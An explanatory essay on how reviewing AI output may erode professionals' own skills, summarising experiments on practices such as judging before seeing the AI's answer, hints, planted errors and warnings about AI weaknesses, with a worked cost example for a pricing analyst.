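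Worry about fading skills, even if justified overall, is of little use when the people who worry aren't the ones who have lost skill. Suppose that 40 of every 100 physicians have lost some skill and 28 worry that they have. If worry is unrelated to actual loss, only about 11 of the 28 who worry will have lost skill, and about 29 of the 40 who have lost skill won't be worried. A hospital that offered refresher courses to those who asked would miss most of the people who needed one.

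### Testing whether a reviewer knows her own level

These surveys measured how many people worry. To find out whether a reviewer judges her own skill correctly, researchers have to ask her to predict her score and then test her. Maier and colleagues' measure, a person's actual score minus the score they predicted, would suit the analyst. Suppose she expects to judge 16 of 20 finished analyses correctly without AI, and gets 16. After two years of reviewing, she takes a similar test and gets 11. If she predicted 16 again, she hadn't noticed her skill fading, whereas a prediction of 11 would show that she had.

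A single test can't distinguish unnoticed decline from long-standing overconfidence. An analyst who predicts a score of 16 and gets 11 today might have predicted 20 and gotten 15 before the AI arrived. Her predictions would have been five points too high both times, but they would have fallen by the same four points as her scores, so she would have noticed her full decline.

Maier and colleagues define a second measure, of whether people are more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones. It compares the analyst's confidence in an analysis she judged correctly with her confidence in one she got wrong. If she was more confident about the first in 90% of such pairs, she has a good sense of the limits of her knowledge, and can send the doubtful cases to a specialist even if her overall skill has declined. If the figure is 50%, her confidence doesn't help her identify which analyses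 need a second look.

No published study seems to have given professionals such a test before and after a long period of reviewing AI output. The analyst can still learn something by occasionally building an analysis by hand, as some professionals already do to stay in practice, and noticing where she gets stuck.

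## Whether the way of reviewing changes the result

An employer worried about its analysts' skills can change how they review or add other work to the job, without having them build everything by hand. Most of the evidence on such practices comes from students and members of the public who were learning something new, so it is less certain how well the practices would preserve an existing skill like the pricing analyst's.

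### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the analyst writes down her own estimate before opening the AI's analysis, a gap between the two figures may lead her to the sold-out weeks. If she sees the AI's figure first, it might look reasonable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study in which physicians reflected more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more shallowly when it agreed.

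*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this practice along with two others meant to make people think: a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, and a button people had to press to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right one 75% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using one of the three designs that made them think first and 49% for people with no AI. The designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. They did not differ significantly from one another.

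Over all the meals, though, people using these designs did no better than those who saw the suggestion straight away (57% and 56%), presumably because they did slightly worse when the AI was right. They also found the designs more complex. The more someone liked a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong, so an employer that lets reviewers choose the tool they like best may get less checking.

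The experiment didn't measure what people could do afterwards without AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, did measure this, in three experiments where people chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. People faced three questions about each fact: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. If their scores rose, the researchers calculated learning as:

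learning = (score afterwards − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A result of 0.3 means that someone closed 30% of the gap between their first score and a perfect one. Each experiment compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI:

| Kind of AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when also given an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
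| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then both | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who chose before seeing the AI's answer made better final decisions, because many then switched to that answer, but they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to learn more, and suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they already knew.

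This result is disappointing for judging first, but it may not apply to the analyst. Choosing between two meals takes a few seconds and uses little knowledge, while making even a rough pricing estimate uses much of the knowledge she needs to keep. She might benefit from making the estimate even if she learned nothing from the AI's explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this with experts.

### Seeing the evidence before the verdict

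People did learn when they saw the explanation without a recommendation. The AI might tell them that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and they had to work out which meal to choose. They learned about as much as people who got an explanation after answering. A second group of participants showed the same pattern.

The AI could show the analyst the promotion weeks, the stock shortages and the estimated effect of price on sales, but hold back its recommendation until she had made her own. She would then have to decide from the evidence, not just check whether it seemed consistent with the AI's recommendation.

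The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, the participants had no special expertise, and the researchers tested them immediately. People who enjoy mentally demanding tasks gained more than others (0.39 against 0.26), so in a pricing team, the staff who already think hardest about their reviews might benefit most.

The experiments also couldn't reveal the risk that the AI's list of evidence leaves out something important. If the AI misreads the sold-out weeks as weak demand, its list won't mention a stock shortage. The analyst can reason well from the list and still get the wrong answer, so she needs to look at the raw sales records at least some of the time.

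### Explanations that anticipate the reviewer's mistake

Most AI systems justify their choices without accounting for what the user is likely to think. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried predicting the choice a person would probably make and explaining how the AI's choice differed from it.

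For example, an ordinary explanation might be that the AI left out the sold-out weeks because they distort the estimate. A contrastive explanation would address the reason a reviewer might keep them, that demand looked weak, by pointing out that customers wanted the product but couldn't buy it. This corrects a misunderstanding that the reviewer could otherwise carry into the next analysis.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's independent decision-making more than ordinary ones did, without making their decisions less accurate. But both groups had AI explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned as much as they would have by doing the task alone. The explanations in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments also contrasted the two meals, and people learned nothing extra when the explanations came with a recommendation. Perhaps the contrast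 helps only when it addresses the mistake a particular person would make.

The practice takes a lot of work to set up because the developer has to know what reviewers tend to get wrong. An experienced analyst's mistakes are probably rarer and harder to predict than a beginner's. If the AI is wrong but argues persuasively that she is mistaken, she could abandon a correct judgement.

### Hints and explanations in place of answers

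A tool that gives hints leaves the person to do the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, in which exam scores fell among those who practised with an open chatbot. In each session at a Turkish school, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without AI or notes. Some classes practised with the open chatbot, some with a guided tutor that gave hints, and some with only their books.

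In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils without AI, who had only their books, averaged 28% in practice and 32% in the exam. Pupils with the open chatbot scored an estimated 42% in practice and 27% in the exam, the 48% gain and 17% loss mentioned earlier. Pupils with the guided tutor scored an estimated 65% in practice and 32% in the exam, so they did 127% better in practice than pupils without AI but no better in the exam.

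The hints may not fully explain the difference between the tutor and the open chatbot. Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The open chatbot had neither, and when the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. However, pupils' exam results on a topic did not clearly depend on how often the chatbot made logical errors in the matching practice problem. Pupils' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils using it as a crutch.

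These pupils had plenty of errors to catch, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. They did much worse during practice on the problems it tended to get wrong, which suggests that many copied its errors. Frequent AI errors give people useful practice at reviewing only if people look for the errors. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that students tend to use standard AI tools as "an answer machine".

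While the analyst built an estimate herself, a hint system might ask her whether the product ever sold out. That would exercise her production skill but give up most of the time the AI saves. Similarly, she could write the analysis and have the AI criticise it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of advertising in which an AI that wrote the first draft lowered the quality of experts' ads, while one that commented on people's own drafts improved the work of non-experts. The study measured the quality of the ads, so it doesn't show what the writers could do later without AI.

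Asking for explanations takes less time. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the experiment with 211 students mentioned earlier. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were about 4 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

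The students who asked the AI for explanations kept their lead and those who had it do the writing lost theirs, but this contrast is weak evidence. After a week, even the lead of those who asked for explanations could be due to chance. Only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, simply had it write for them, and they had chosen to work that way.

Experiments that assign people a way of using AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered learners towards doing more of the thinking, for instance with a fixed sequence of prompts, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. In four, including Bastani and colleagues', these learners later scored higher on tests than those who used the same AI in the ordinary way. In another, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. Fan describes a trial with 329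 students in which those given only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those told what to change. Telling a reviewer to "think critically" may therefore achieve little.

In an experiment reported in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, practising patent lawyers used an AI for three months and wrote better drafts with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers outperformed a comparison group that hadn't had the tool. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The experiment varied access to AI, not how people reviewed its drafts. Still, it suggests that experts can get better at the work itself while using an AI for months.

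### Regular work without AI

The simplest way to stay good at producing work is to keep producing it. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about overreliance on autopilot, advised pilots to use it less so that they could fly safely when it failed. The advice was a precaution and doesn't establish how much practice is enough.

In the Microsoft survey, 43% of advanced AI users said they deliberately did some work without AI, but nobody tested whether this preserved their skills.

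What someone practises probably matters as much as how often. The airline pilots in the simulator study could still control the plane but had trouble keeping track of where they were. By analogy, the analyst should practise deciding which weeks to leave out and how far to trust an estimate, more than remembering the software's menus. Choosing the cases at random would help, because she might otherwise pick ones she already knows how to do. She could also compare her result with the AI's afterwards, which would give her employer an independent check on the AI.

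Even frequent unaided work may not preserve expertise if people come to rely on AI the rest of the time. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell, although changes in the patients may explain part of the drop.

Working without AI also shows who can still do the job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Some solved more problems at the first attempt and did less rapid trial and error, which suggested help from AI. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern markedly more strongly improved about 6% less than average. There was no clear link between the pattern and improvement among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI.

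The researcher thinks qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. But the researcher inferred AI use from people's submissions and didn't assign anyone to use it, so other explanations are possible.

### Planted errors with feedback

As the AI improves, the analyst has fewer real errors to practise on. A manager could slip in two flawed analyses a week and tell her afterwards whether she had caught them. This would give her regular practice and her employer a record of the errors she missed.

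What she practises depends on which errors the manager plants. If the manager keeps planting the promotion-week mistake, she mainly improves her model of the AI's errors. Mistakes made by colleagues or other AI systems would exercise her evaluation skill, because she couldn't find them by checking the usual places.

The experiments with faulty decimal solutions and planted programming bugs partly support this, though only the decimal experiment measured learning. In Gajos and Mamykina's three experiments, people learned about twice as much when feedback included an explanation as when they were told only "right" or "wrong". The manager should therefore explain why the sold-out weeks matter, not just report that the analyst caught one of the two errors.

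More frequent errors might also keep her looking for them, since radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. But planted errors could make her reject more good analyses, which wastes time. Somebody also has to invent realistic errors and make sure that none of them affects actual shop prices. Reviewers may learn to spot the kinds of errors the manager tends to plant instead of the ones the AI makes.

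### Telling reviewers where the AI errs

After an update, an employer could test the new system and tell reviewers if it often misreads sold-out weeks. They would then no longer have to discover this through costly mistakes.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the effect of warning people about the kinds of cases an AI usually gets wrong. The 225 participants, recruited online, sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, labelled satellite images, or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with the warnings.

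On the hotel reviews and the birds, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. This was not true of the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. People with the warnings were not clearly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without them.

The warnings helped in different ways. With two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people working alone, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. With hotel reviews, the warnings didn't help people judge the cases the warnings covered. People who saw the warnings did better overall mainly because they relied more on the AI in the other cases, where it was usually right.

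Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew the AI was probably wrong about a hotel review still didn't know whether to overrule it. A reviewer needs evaluation skill to use a warning. The analyst can act on a note about sold-out weeks because she knows how they affect an estimate, while the temp may know only that something could be wrong with it.

With warnings, a reviewer learns which errors the AI tends to make much faster than she would from experience. But warnings give her no practice at building an analysis, so there is no reason to expect them to preserve her ability to produce one. They could also make a new kind of error more dangerous, if she assumes that anything missing from the list of known weaknesses is safe. The study didn't test people on errors missing from the list, or test them later without the AI.

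### What the practices would cost

Suppose the analyst reviews 40 analyses a week at 15 minutes each, which takes 10 hours. Making two small analyses from scratch, at three hours each, would add 6 hours, an increase of 60%. If her employer keeps the total at 10 hours, she has 4 hours left for reviewing, or 6 minutes per analysis. The practice would help her keep up her skill at making analyses but leave too little time to review them well.

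Doing one small analysis every four weeks would add an average of 45 minutes a week, but no study shows whether that is enough. Writing down her own estimate for ten of the 40 analyses, at 6 minutes each, would add an hour. Reviewing two planted errors would add half an hour. Preparing the errors would also take time, which would be easier to justify in a large team because every analyst could review the same ones.

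None of the studies tested whether these practices stop experienced reviewers from losing skill, so the second column of this table rests partly on what each practice requires people to do:

| Practice | Skill it is most likely to protect | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Evaluation skill, and some production skill if she makes a real estimate | Moderate for resisting wrong answers; no learning found in the one experiment that tested it | A few minutes per review, and people find it more complex |
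| Seeing the evidence before the verdict | Evaluation skill | One experiment and a replication, with immediate tests of the public | Slower decisions, and the AI may leave out evidence |
| Explanations that anticipate her mistake | Evaluation skill | One large experiment, compared only with other explanations | Developers must predict what reviewers get wrong |
| Hints or explanations in place of answers | Production skill with hints; evaluation skill with explanations | Several randomised experiments with learners, mostly favourable | Hints give up much of the time saved |
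| Regular work without AI | Production skill, and probably evaluation skill | Plausible from research on skill decay, but no direct test of how much is needed | Six hours a week in the example |
| Planted errors with feedback | Evaluation skill, if the errors vary | Good for pupils correcting worked solutions; untested for professionals | Preparing realistic errors and keeping them out of real decisions |
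| Telling reviewers where the AI errs | Model of the AI's errors | Mixed results in three short tasks | Testing the AI again after every update |
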